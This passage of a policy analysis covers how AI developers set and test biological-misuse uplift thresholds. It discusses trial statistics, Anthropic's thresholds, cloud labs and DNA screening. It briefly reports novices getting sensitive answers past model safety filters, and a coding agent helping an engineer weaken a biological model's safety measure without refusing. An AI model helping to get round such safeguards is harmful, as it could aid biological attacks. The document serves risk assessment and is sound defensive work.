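Anthropic also expressed the upper line as "raw uplift ≥ 0.8", but did not define the term. If it means that the AI group must score 80 percentage points more than the internet group, this line was also out of reach, because the AI group would have had to score 105%. If it means that the AI group must score at least 80%, an uplift of 3.2× would have been enough. The next table uses the first reading.

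| Internet group's score | Score needed for 2.8× | Score needed for 5× | Score needed for 80 points more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 50% | 90% |
| 20% | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 70% | 125% | 105% |

The two forms of the upper line match only when the internet group scores 20%, so Anthropic may have expected a score close to that. A developer can avoid the problem by first running a small pilot with people who have only internet access. It can then check that a model could reach the line, and state the line as both a score and a ratio.

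A ratio of scores also differs from a ratio of chances of success. Every participant in the planning trial had at least one critical failure, a mistake serious enough that the plan would probably not work. The average score could therefore rise from 25% to 63% while the chance of a working plan stayed close to zero. Expected harm depends on the chance of success, so a limit on harm cannot be converted directly into a limit on rubric scores.

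Anthropic acknowledges that written trials are much weaker stand-ins for real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and tacit knowledge. It says it used a similar uplift threshold anyway, to be conservative. This choice is conservative if models help people more with writing a plan than with carrying it out.

### The twofold line and the expert trials

The 2× line in Anthropic's documents comes from a separate trial of help to experts. Anthropic asked people with PhD-level expertise to write a detailed laboratory method for a difficult virology task, with or without a model. For Claude Opus 4.5, it registered two lines in advance, an average score more than twice the internet group's and an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18. Crossing either would be "an important signal of increasing model capabilities". Anthropic did not attach an action to that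 signal, so neither line was a complete tripwire.

| Model | Days allowed | Average score with the model | Uplift over the internet group | Average critical failures (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | — | 40.3% | 1.32× | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 49.8% | 1.82× | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 66.8% | 1.97× | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 52% | — | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | — | — | — | 4.3 |

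Opus 4.5's score fell about one percentage point short of the twofold line. Its score and uplift imply that the internet group averaged about 34%, which puts the line at about 68%. Only a very large trial could distinguish 1.97× from 2×. Anthropic still counted the result as below the line, although it had treated Opus 4's 2.53× as too close to 2.8× to be reassuring. The two trials' lines were set for different dangers, and Anthropic called those in the expert trial highly conservative. Even so, a developer should decide beforehand how close to a line a result must be to count as crossing it.

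The longer trial also shows how a ratio can hide an improvement. With four days instead of two, the internet group scored about 34% instead of 27%, so it was harder for the AI group to double that score. The AI group's lead grew from about 22 points with Opus 4 to 33 points with Opus 4.5, but the ratio of the two groups' scores rose only from 1.82 to 1.97.

In its documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic then lowered the failure line from 4.5 to 1.8, which is harder for a model to reach, and no longer mentioned the twofold line. Anthropic said that, after further analysis and advice from experts, it considered 1.8 more representative of the obstacles people meet when they turn a complex written method into physical work. Opus 4.6 crossed neither line, with 6.6 failures. The next model in the table, Mythos Preview, averaged 4.3 failures, according to *Section 2*, a third party's online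 summary of the model's documentation. That would have crossed the original line but is far from the new one.

Anthropic's rubric is strict enough that even one critical failure would probably ruin a method. If all 18 failures were equally likely and independent, about one method in 180 would contain none at an average of 4.5 failures, compared with about one in seven at an average of 1.8. By this rough estimate, the original line was strict, as Anthropic said, but the new one may be too loose, because a well-funded team could write several methods and have specialists check them. If some participants are much better than others, the share of methods without a critical failure would be even higher at the same average. A tripwire based directly on that share would avoid these assumptions.

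Anthropic published the new threshold together with the first result it applied to, so outsiders could not tell which came first. The two documents also give different figures for Opus 4.5. The earlier one gives 66.8% and 5.8 failures, and the later one gives 61% and 5.6. These gaps are small, but the gap between the percentages is several times larger than the margin by which Opus 4.5 missed the twofold threshold.

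In another trial for Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a registered rule that required both a significant difference between the AI and internet groups and full success by at least some participants. Twenty people with doctorates in molecular biology had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new biological workflows. The AI group scored about twice as high as the internet group, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

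The second condition makes this a better rule than a ratio alone, but the first condition is weak in such a small trial. With ten people in each group, a model would have to raise scores by about 1.3 standard deviations for the trial to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. Anthropic also found no significant difference between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, but a trial of this size would probably have missed any difference that wasn't very large.

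Anthropic ran two uplift trials on Mythos Preview, the virology trial and one based on a catastrophic biology scenario. According to *Section 2*, the graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Anthropic has since released several stronger models, including the one introduced in *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Human trials have become more important to its decisions as automated tests have saturated. According to MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, Anthropic's judgement about help to experts depends on evaluations that people carry out.

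### What the largest wet-lab trial could detect

The trial by Hong and colleagues tested physical work, and 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group finished three core laboratory tasks. Its 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants received goals but no methods, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The AI group could use the strongest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

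The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the AI group. At those rates, a trial with about 75 people in each group would have had a 90% chance of detecting the difference. But only nine people across both groups finished all three tasks.

Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that their trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. This means that if the models had helped that much, the trial would have failed to find a statistically significant difference almost two times in three.

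The finding of "no significant difference" was therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose a developer had thought there was a 10% chance that the models doubled the odds of success and a 90% chance that they made no difference. By Bayes' rule, the finding should have lowered the 10% only to about 7%. If the trial had had 80% power, the same finding would have lowered it to about 2.3%.

The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, is more useful to a developer. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This rules out an effect large enough to reach a 5× tripwire, at least for these participants and models over eight weeks, but it doesn't rule out reaching a 2× tripwire, because the models might have doubled the success rate.

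### Choosing the line and the sample size together

The next table shows roughly how many people each group would need for an 80% chance of detecting a given uplift. The figures come from the standard normal approximation for a two-sided test at the 5% level, not from the trial.

| Success without the model | To detect a doubling | To detect a tripling | To detect a fivefold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
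| 1% | 2,316 | 766 | 282 |
| 6.6% | 318 | 100 | 32 |
| 18.8% | 87 | 23 | Under 10 |

The formula behind the table is

people per group = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] ÷ (q − p)²

where p is the success rate without the model, q is the rate with it, and 7.85 reflects the chosen power and significance level. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement. That would reduce the numbers for the 6.6% baseline to about 250 for a doubling and 25 for a fivefold rise. Exact methods require somewhat larger groups when successes are rare.

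By this estimate, their trial could reliably detect about a tripling. A wrong guess about the baseline greatly affects what a trial can detect. To detect a doubling, 87 people in each group would have been enough at the success rate the researchers expected, but they would have needed more than three times as many at the rate they observed. They estimate that the models' help on a typical task amounts to a 1.4-fold rise, and detecting that from a baseline of 6.6% would take about 1,640 people in each group.

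Smaller wet-lab trials can detect only very large effects. Hong and colleagues say that earlier trials were rare, and that they were short, pilots with ten or fewer participants, or both. The pilot that Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran with OpenAI is one of these. In a trial with five people in each group, a one-sided test would be significant only if the AI group had at least four more successes than the other. Such a pilot can show whether the tasks are too hard or whether participants understand the equipment, but its result should not trigger a tripwire or release a developer from one.

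Ruling out an effect of a given size requires a separate calculation. Suppose 6.6% of people succeed with or without the model. The trial would need about 460 people in each group for an 80% chance that the confidence interval ends below 2×, and about 86 in each group for the same chance that it ends below 5×.

A developer that can afford 150 participants may therefore be tempted to set its tripwire at 5×, because a trial of that size can test it. If the developer estimates that even a doubling would cause too much harm, a 5× tripwire would let a dangerous model through. The developer should base the tripwire on its limit on harm, then choose a trial large enough to test it. If that trial is too expensive, the developer can choose a task at which more people succeed, give participants more time, or keep the safeguards in place without a trial.

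The rule also needs an outcome for inconclusive results. A developer could act if the measured uplift is above the line, remove safeguards only if the whole confidence interval is below it, and otherwise keep the safeguards on. With a line at 2×, the safeguards would stay on after Hong and colleagues' result. Anthropic already uses three outcomes for some automated virology tasks. A score below 50% counts as a rule-out, a score above 80% as a rule-in, and anything between leads to further evaluation.

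### Ratios, points, days and errors

A developer can measure uplift as a ratio of success rates or as a difference in percentage points. The argument for a ratio is that it can stay the same between a trial and the real world. A trial leaves out some stages of an attack, such as obtaining materials. If only one person in a hundred would get through those stages, with or without the model, an increase from 6.6% to 13.2% in the trial becomes an increase from 0.066% to 0.132% in the real world. The ratio is still 2, but the difference falls from 6.6 percentage points to 0.066.

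Tripwires based on ratios fail when the baseline is high. Hong and colleagues found the clearest sign of help in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. A twofold tripwire could never trip on that task, because even if everyone in the AI group succeeded, their rate would be only 1.8 times the internet group's. When the baseline is very low, a ratio can exaggerate the danger. An increase from one success in 10,000 attempts to five is fivefold, but it adds only four successes per 10,000 attempts.

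The difference in points is a closer measure of harm, because the added harm rises in proportion to it. On the trial's main outcome, the internet group did 1.4 points better than the AI group, with a plausible range from about nine points better to about six points worse. Righetti estimates that ten extra points would add 12,000 deaths a year. If the trial's tasks matched those behind that estimate, a result with no significant difference would still be compatible with more than 7,000 added deaths a year.

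A tripwire can use the ratio where few people succeed unaided and the difference where many do. The developer should state in advance which measure applies at which baseline success rate.

Time saved is a third measure. The AI group succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and with fewer attempts, but the researchers found no significant time saving on the other tasks or on the main outcome. Because participants worked on several tasks at once, the six days reflect their overall efficiency more than the time this task took. Saving time matters little for a novice who would never finish, and most for experts, who may succeed eventually without the model, and for anyone who has to finish before being discovered.

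Counting the steps people complete is more sensitive than counting final successes. Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of a DNA-assembly task. Using a statistical model, they estimated a probability of between 81% and 96% on each task that AI helped people get further. The 21 steps are much weaker evidence than 21 separate trials would be, because the same people took part throughout and had to complete the early steps before reaching the later ones.

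Progress through the steps would suit an alert threshold that requires a longer or larger trial. An attacker could keep working for longer than eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues think that people who reach the later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. But someone who gets further and still fails has not made a weapon, so a step count is a poor reason to stop a release.

Anthropic's expert trials also measure critical failures, the mistakes that would stop a written method from working. The measure relies on graders recognising every fatal mistake, and on the assumption that the user would not recognise them. An expert might correct several at the bench, so the same number of failures is more worrying when the user is an expert than when the user is a novice.

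### Novices or experts as participants

The main reason to recruit novices is that most companies' thresholds concern them. But novices may use the model badly in a trial. Hong and colleagues' participants had four hours of training in using language models. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze, although recognizing whether cells are healthy is partly a visual skill. On the DNA-assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but did not ask for the correct materials more often.

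The researchers suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group believed less and less that the models were helping, while the internet group increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

A determined attacker could practise using a model for longer than four hours, so the trial may underestimate what a skilled user could achieve. But people in the AI group who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which is some evidence that participants lacked more than practice. Hong and colleagues advise against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models were from mid-2025, and one of the strongest, GPT-5, became available to participants only on August 7, about two weeks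 before the trial ended.

Ho and Berg point out that wet-lab trials can overestimate uplift if the stand-in task is too easy or the laboratory is already equipped, since a real attacker might have to build one. Trials can also underestimate it if they are too short or if the participants are less motivated than an attacker. Hong and colleagues' trial provided the laboratory and materials and tested the tasks separately, so it could not show whether anyone would have managed the whole process alone. Giving novices an outsourced laboratory would change which barriers a trial measures.

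The trial also showed how hard it is to predict which skills will stop a beginner. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye from a mentor. But more than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor. The later tasks were much harder than the researchers' pilot tests and expert advisers had suggested. Anthropic reports that the experts it surveyed generally consider tacit knowledge important, but that some think its importance as a barrier may be overstated.

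Experts are the right participants when the danger is a skilled team making something new. They can also judge a model's advice and correct its mistakes, so a trial with experts comes closer to showing the most help anyone could get from the model. But a high score without the model leaves less room for the uplift ratio to rise. In the Opus 4.5 trial, the internet group averaged about 34%, so even a perfect score with the model would have been an uplift of about 3×.

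A threshold set for experts therefore should not be applied to novices without a separate reason. Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor for a novice with a known weapon, and their example value is a twofold uplift. In Anthropic's trials, twofold uplift was a threshold for people with PhD-level expertise, and it applied to their scores on a written method, whereas the floor concerns the chance of completing an attack.

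People with some laboratory training fall between the two, and SecureBio considers them the most likely to do harm first. They are also easier to study. If about 19% of them could complete a task without a model, 87 people in each group would be enough to detect a doubling of that rate, compared with 318 at the novices' success rate. Hong and colleagues found no significant sign that earlier biology experience changed how much AI helped with growing cells, but all their participants were beginners, so this is poor evidence about people with a year or two of training. A negative result among trained people would not rule out the model helping novices, who have more to learn and might gain more.

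## How does access to wet labs and cloud labs move a tripwire?

Most biology tripwires are based on the assumption that advice alone helps little while hands-on laboratory work stays hard. A developer can therefore see its model outscore virologists on written questions and still expect most novices to fail in the lab. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published in 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that AI can give sophisticated laboratory guidance but cannot yet replace the materials and physical experiments needed to make a harmful pathogen.

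CSIS cites two results that support this. In one study, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a difficult virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. But in the trial by Hong and colleagues, where novices had to do the lab work themselves, the models made no significant difference. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's work programme, *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, says that higher scores on knowledge tests may be poor evidence of added risk while attackers lack materials, practical skill or laboratory capacity.

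Someone who pays a laboratory to do the work faces different obstacles. Anterola and colleagues call the reassurance that comes from the difficulty of the physical stages a "monitored, time-limited assumption". If those stages become easier, a tripwire could be in the wrong place even if the model has not changed.

### The same uplift with easier laboratory work

Suppose an attack has three stages. A novice has a 0.5 chance of getting the knowledge right, a 0.02 chance of carrying out the laboratory work and a 0.2 chance of completing the rest (all figures are invented). The overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.002. If a model raises the first figure to 1, the overall chance rises to 0.004, which is an uplift of 2× and an absolute increase of 0.002.

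Now suppose the novice can hire competent help, which raises the chance of carrying out the laboratory work to 0.2. The total chance of success is then 0.02 without the model and 0.04 with it. The uplift is still 2×, but the added risk is 0.02, ten times what it was before.

A developer that tolerates an added risk of 0.002 would have to lower its tripwire if laboratory work became easier. By the earlier formula, the highest acceptable uplift is 1 + T ÷ B, where T is the tolerable added risk and B is the risk without the model. This limit is 1 + 0.002 ÷ 0.002, or 2×, when laboratory work is hard, and 1 + 0.002 ÷ 0.02, or 1.1×, when the novice can hire help. If easier laboratory work also encouraged more people to try, the tripwire would have to be lower still.

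No practical trial could test for an uplift of 1.1×. Even if one person in ten completed the trial's task without the model, the developer would need nearly 15,000 people in each group to detect an increase to 11%. The developer would then have to keep its safeguards on regardless of any trial's results, or find another way to reduce the risk.

The uplift thresholds Anthropic has used, from 2× to 5×, are all ratios. A ratio can stay the same when the other stages get easier, so a developer that uses one has to recalculate it whenever the risk without the model changes.

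### What outside customers can buy

*Cloud Labs and Other New Actors in the Biotechnology Ecosystem* (Brockmann, Héau and Maletta, 2025) describes how a cloud lab works. A customer creates a profile with personal details, an academic or commercial affiliation and payment information, then plans the experiment in the provider's software. The customer can send in samples or use the provider's materials. Robots run the experiment, and the customer can often watch the data arrive and adjust the instructions. The provider then sends a report and sometimes the physical products.

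According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), Carnegie Mellon University established the first large university cloud lab, using a platform from the company Emerald Cloud Lab. The American biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks launched its own service for outside customers in 2026. The company says customers can use more than 70 instruments remotely. They can submit a protocol in ordinary language to an AI agent, which checks whether the machines can run it and quotes a price.

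Ginkgo Cloud Lab's catalogue lists mainly standard services for making and measuring proteins. Most cost between $39 and $199 a sample and take from five days to three weeks. At the lowest price, a batch of 96 samples would cost about $3,700. The catalogue also includes instructions for AI agents for placing an order.

The price list shows that, for some standard procedures, customers can pay for bench work they don't have the skill to do themselves. But these services are routine, so the list is poor evidence about whether a novice could get dangerous work done. The developer needs to know whether the bottlenecks in its own threat model are also becoming work that an unskilled customer can pay for.

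### What people still did when a model designed the experiments

OpenAI and Ginkgo tested how much of a research project a model and an automated laboratory could do together. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing a harmless fluorescent protein outside living cells. Software checked that each design was complete and that the machines could carry it out. Robots ran the experiments, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round.

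The system tested 29,527 different mixtures in six rounds over six months, though OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* gives the count as more than 36,000. The best mixture produced the protein at $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier work, and gave 27% more protein per litre. These prices cover only the ingredients of the reaction, not the project's other costs, such as the use of a large automated laboratory for half a year.

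People did part of the work. Ginkgo's staff prepared reagents and loaded and unloaded the machines. When repeated tests of the same mixture gave very different results, people changed the stock solutions and checked by hand how well the machines dispensed them. They bought additional ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, and between rounds they improved the DNA template and the cell extract. Later they gave the model internet access and a copy of the paper that reported the previous record.

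The $422 result comes from small tubes, which Smith and colleagues describe testing by hand. The best mixture yielded about 3 grams of protein per litre in those tubes, but about 0.3 grams per litre in the small wells that the robots used for most of the project. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* called the results measurable but the limitations significant.

GPT-5's success in the project does not show that a novice could have done the same, because the laboratory's skilled staff noticed and corrected faults. But a customer who hires a laboratory may benefit from its staff's skill as well as its machines, if the staff are willing to do the work.

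The project also shows a weakness in the part of OpenAI's Critical threshold that covers a model working with no human involved. On a strict reading, a model would stay below it if a single technician had to load the reagents. A better measure would be how much skill the remaining people need and whether they would have to understand the purpose of the work.

### Instructing a robot

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested the narrower skill of writing code that directs a pipetting robot to join pieces of DNA, a routine procedure in molecular biology. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored perfectly in all ten runs. Nine human experts, who had up to five hours and no AI help, averaged 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

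The comparison is weaker evidence of the models' skill in biology than it appears, because the experts had to know both molecular biology and programming, and some of their mistakes were in the code. The score is still relevant to instructing a robot, since a customer needs both skills to do that.

Liu and colleagues then ran scripts from an older model, o4-mini-high, on a real robot. A human assistant gave the model a commercial kit's instructions and photographs of the robot, told it where the materials were, and passed back any error messages. The procedure worked in all three attempts, but three successes are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 37%.

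The model did better on the real robot than in simulation. Liu and colleagues think this was because the model did not always check its own work in the simulation, whereas on the robot the assistant kept returning errors until the script ran. A developer that tested only the model's first attempt would therefore underestimate what a customer could achieve over several exchanges. The model rarely refused this task, as one would expect for ordinary laboratory work.

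### Agents that operate design software

Cloud labs affect the physical stages of an attack, while biological design tools affect the design stage. These tools are specialised AI models that predict or propose biological structures, and until recently users needed training in computational biology. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven AI agents could choose and operate such tools. The agents managed the initial steps, which could lower the expertise a user needs. Lee and colleagues did not conclude that the agents could produce dangerous designs, and called for targeted tests of that ability.

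Agents can also modify these tools. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, describes how one of the three, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used a coding agent to weaken a safety measure in a published biological model. The work took a weekend and cost about $760. She chose the goal, rented the computers and corrected some problems, while the agent did most of the technical work without refusing.

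But the modified model's improvement on unseen data was not statistically significant, and earlier researchers had already published useful code. Righetti and colleagues think the modified model poses little danger because better public models exist, but they worry that safeguards that depend on coding being difficult may not last.

A design still has to work in the laboratory. CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. The project required expert researchers, specially adapted models, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening.

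About one in 18 tested designs worked, so the number of designs a team can test matters as much as the number it can generate. Automated laboratories could therefore make a design model more useful to an expert team, even if they didn't help a novice. For thresholds about experts, such as Anthropic's CB-2, a developer should estimate the combined gain from the model and the laboratory.

### Why sceptics expect cloud labs to matter little

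*No, there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay from March 2026, argues that people have exaggerated both the number of cloud labs and what they can do. A 2025 RAND report counted 15 cloud-lab organisations worldwide, but the essay suggests that most are internal platforms that outsiders cannot use, which leaves a handful of commercial providers with few customers. Contracts with Emerald Cloud Lab reportedly start above $250,000 a year.

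The technical obstacles may matter more than the price. Each provider has its own software, and customers usually need help from the provider's staff to adapt a procedure to the machines. The effort is worthwhile for testing many samples the same way, as GPT-5 did, but seldom for a small, unusual project. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* similarly finds cloud labs unsuited to work that needs custom apparatus, constant physical improvisation or an expert's manual skill.

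Brockmann and colleagues add that customers still need laboratory experience to define an experiment well and anticipate where it might fail. They cannot watch the work in person, so may notice mistakes late. Even a successful customer would get help only with developing and testing something. Producing it in quantity would likely attract attention, and the customer would still have to complete the later stages of making a weapon.

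Cloud lab software also records what customers order and what the machines do, and staff ask about the purpose of unfamiliar work. An attacker working alone at home would leave fewer records.

These are good reasons to doubt that cloud labs have already made laboratory work ten times easier for an attacker. Suppose novices have a 0.02 chance of succeeding with their own hands and a 0.005 chance through a service. If the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is about 0.025. The tripwire would fall from 2× to 1.8×, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the other figures.

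The argument about price is already weaker for standard services. The essay quotes the biosecurity specialist Tessa Alexanian as saying that starting with a cloud lab was more like establishing a client relationship than opening an account and placing an order. For a short list of procedures, Ginkgo's catalogue now comes close to letting customers open an account and place an order. Sceptics can reasonably answer that these procedures are not the ones that matter, but a developer should check whether that remains true as the list grows.

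The essay treats contract research organisations, whose human staff carry out experiments for clients, as a greater concern because people can handle unusual work that robots cannot. A developer that looked only at robots would miss this older form of outsourcing. The relevant quantity for a tripwire is the chance that a customer could get the work done, whether by a machine or a person.

### How screening can move the tripwire back

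A laboratory can refuse an order based on customer screening, which checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate reason for the work, or order screening, which checks what they have asked for. Both reduce the chance that the laboratory will help an attacker, so they affect how much uplift from a model a developer can tolerate.

In the invented example, if a novice has a 0.02 chance of doing the laboratory work alone and a 0.1 chance through a service with no screening, the chance that both routes fail is 0.98 × 0.9, or 0.882. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.118. If screening stops nine in ten attempts to misuse the service, the chance of success through the service falls to 0.01 and the combined chance falls to about 0.03.

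The table shows how this moves the tripwire if the developer tolerates an added risk of 0.002. The chances for the other two stages are unchanged.

| How the novice can get the work done | Chance of completing the laboratory stage | Whole attack without the model | Whole attack with the model | Highest acceptable uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own hands only | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 2× |
| Own hands or a service without screening | 0.118 | 0.0118 | 0.0236 | 1.17× |
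| Own hands or a service; screening stops half | 0.069 | 0.0069 | 0.0138 | 1.29× |
| Own hands or a service; screening stops nine in ten | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.006 | 1.67× |
| Own hands or a service; screening stops 99 in 100 | 0.021 | 0.0021 | 0.0042 | 1.95× |

Screening that stops half of the attempts barely moves the tripwire back. Stopping nine in ten reverses most of the shift caused by access to the service, and stopping 99 in 100 reverses nearly all of the rest. Even perfect screening would leave the tripwire at 2×, because the novice could still try without the service.

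Screening coverage matters as well as accuracy. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, reported that most, but not all, cloud labs screened orders for malicious activity. Suppose half of all services screen as well as in the nine-in-ten example, and an attacker picks one at random. The combined chance is then about 0.074, and the tripwire should be near 1.27×. An attacker who deliberately chose an unscreened service would face no screening, so the tripwire would return to 1.17×.

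The calculation also assumes that the model does not help customers get past the checks. The models did worst on ABC-Bench's DNA-order screening task, and several of the newest ones refused every attempt. Those refusals are useful, but a developer should estimate how well screening works against people who have its model, since the tripwire is about those people.

### What the current rules cover

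The United States published a national policy on DNA screening on November 5, 2026. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*, reports that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and desktop DNA-making machines from approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identities and screen orders for potentially dangerous sequences. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, so the last should apply by about October 2027.

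Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified DNA screening real progress. But the policy applies only to federally funded researchers in the United States. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress could extend the system to everyone else using existing legislative text. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes suppliers will choose to screen all their customers anyway, and criticises some of the policy's wording as vague.

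Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules on machines apply only to new ones, while manufacturers are merely encouraged to buy back or replace those already in use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology must oversee much of the work, and Endy doubts it will have enough money. A developer could easily overestimate the policy's effect if it considered only the written rules and not who would enforce them.

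The policy, as 王 describes it, regulates the supply of DNA and of machines that make it, but it is not a general rule for laboratories that run experiments for customers. Screening DNA could stop some dangerous projects before they reached a cloud lab, but a developer should not assume that every laboratory service checks its own customers and orders.

Export controls provide some additional protection. Brockmann and colleagues explain that sending listed biological materials to a cloud lab in another country may require a licence, and so may sending back products or technical data. Authorities can also require a licence for unlisted items if they suspect a link to a weapons programme. These rules cover transfers across borders, and many new companies know little about them.

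There is also disagreement about what screeners should check. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) described a federal standard, due on October 13, that would require suppliers to identify sequences that are dangerous because of what they do. Earlier screening looked for resemblance to known threats. On October 2, suppliers were still waiting for guidance on how to apply the new standard.

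In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) doubt that anyone can yet predict biological function reliably. They propose three tiers of customer checks, modelled on banks' anti-money-laundering rules, for access to biological AI tools. If they are right, a supplier may get more protection from checking its customers than from examining their orders. A developer estimating how many attempts screening would stop should therefore ask for separate evidence on customer checks and order checks.

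*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes parallel screening efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. Hopkins thinks American purchasing rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would want access to the American market. This is plausible, but a developer should wait for suppliers to adopt the rules before relaxing a tripwire.

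Screening can also get worse after it is in place. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* recounts a 2025 study that found a weakness in the software that suppliers used to check orders. The researchers had not shown that the sequences the software missed would be dangerous, and suppliers received fixes before the study appeared. Until then, a developer that relied on the software would still have overestimated its accuracy.

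A developer should therefore count screening only if it is in force, covers the services an attacker might use and has passed a recent independent test. In the example, the developer would keep the tripwire at 1.17× until it had evidence that the screening met these conditions, then raise the tripwire to 1.67×. It can decide in advance what evidence would justify relying on screening it cannot control.

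### The trial that is still missing

*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with another study from February 2026, in which novices answered biology questions on a computer with or without AI models. Those with models were about four times as accurate as those without, and they outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. Nearly 90% said they had no difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safety filters.

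Neither study tested a novice who uses a model to plan an experiment and then hires trained staff or a cloud lab to carry it out. *From Protocol to Pipette* calls this the next important experiment, because most of the barriers that stopped Hong and colleagues' participants would largely disappear.

Researchers could give novices a harmless project and divide them into four groups: one with a model, one with a hired laboratory, one with both, and one with neither. The laboratory would know that the project was safe and would carry out each order as written. The trial could show whether a model helps more when someone else does the physical work. Researchers would have to decide beforehand how much advice the laboratory's staff could give, because a technician might correct mistakes the trial was meant to count.

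Outsourcing the laboratory work could also make a trial easier to interpret. In the invented example, 1% of novices complete both the knowledge and laboratory stages when they do the work themselves, and a trial would need about 2,300 people in each group to detect a doubling of that rate. When they outsource the laboratory work, 10% complete both stages, and about 200 people in each group would be enough.

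The result would be relevant only if real laboratories would accept similar work. To estimate whether they would, the developer could separately ask providers how they would handle different kinds of customers and orders, without placing any dangerous orders. It could then combine the two estimates, since a novice needs both a usable plan and a laboratory willing to carry it out.

### Which tests should count for more

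As laboratory work becomes easier to buy, a trial in which novices do everything themselves provides less reassurance. A null result would still be informative about people working alone, but not about people who pay a lab to do the work. Tests of written planning would become more informative, because the main objection to them has been that a good plan is of little use to someone who cannot carry it out.

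A developer should give more weight to tests of planning in which the model has to choose a sequence of experiments, respond to disappointing results and revise the plan. GPT-5 did this over six rounds with real data.

Design tests should measure whether an agent can choose suitable biological software, operate it and improve on its output. Researchers can use harmless targets and check some designs in a laboratory. Righetti and colleagues also want developers to test whether agents can modify or build biological models, because most current tests cover only whether an agent can use them.

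A test of whether a model can instruct a laboratory should start from a written method and end with an order that the laboratory can run. The developer could record how many orders pass the provider's checks, how many produce the intended result, and how often a person has to correct something. CSIS lists the remaining human interventions among the things that dangerous-capability evaluations should measure. The tripwire should include both the number of these interventions and the skill they require.

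Another calculation with invented numbers shows how much uplift a developer could miss by leaving out this ability. Suppose a novice without a model would succeed through a service one time in 100, because ordering the right work takes expertise, and the model raises this to one time in 10. If the model also raises knowledge from 0.5 to 1, the chance of completing the attack rises from about 0.003 to 0.024, an uplift of nearly 8×, whereas a test of knowledge alone would measure 2×.

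Passing one of these tests should not by itself count as proof of danger. A model that can write code for a routine procedure may be unable to guide a complicated project, and many legitimate biologists need this kind of help. NTI says that tool use and troubleshooting are stronger evidence of risk if they let a user complete a step the user otherwise could not. The developer therefore has to name that step before running the test.

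### Which outside events should force a review

Developers usually reconsider their tripwires when they have a new model. But laboratory services and screening rules can change at any time, so events outside the company should also prompt some reviews. Each of the following events would change a figure in the calculation.

| Event | What the developer should recalculate | Likely effect on the tripwire |
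|---|---|---|
| A laboratory service begins selling a procedure that had been a bottleneck, or lowers its prices enough for one person to afford it | The chance of getting the laboratory work done | Lower |
| A trial shows novices completing a safe but difficult project through a hired laboratory | The same chance, and how much the model contributes to it | Lower |
| Researchers find a weakness in screening, or a government delays or withdraws a rule | The share of misuse that screening stops | Lower until someone fixes the problem |
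| A screening rule takes effect and independent tests show that it works | The same share | Higher |
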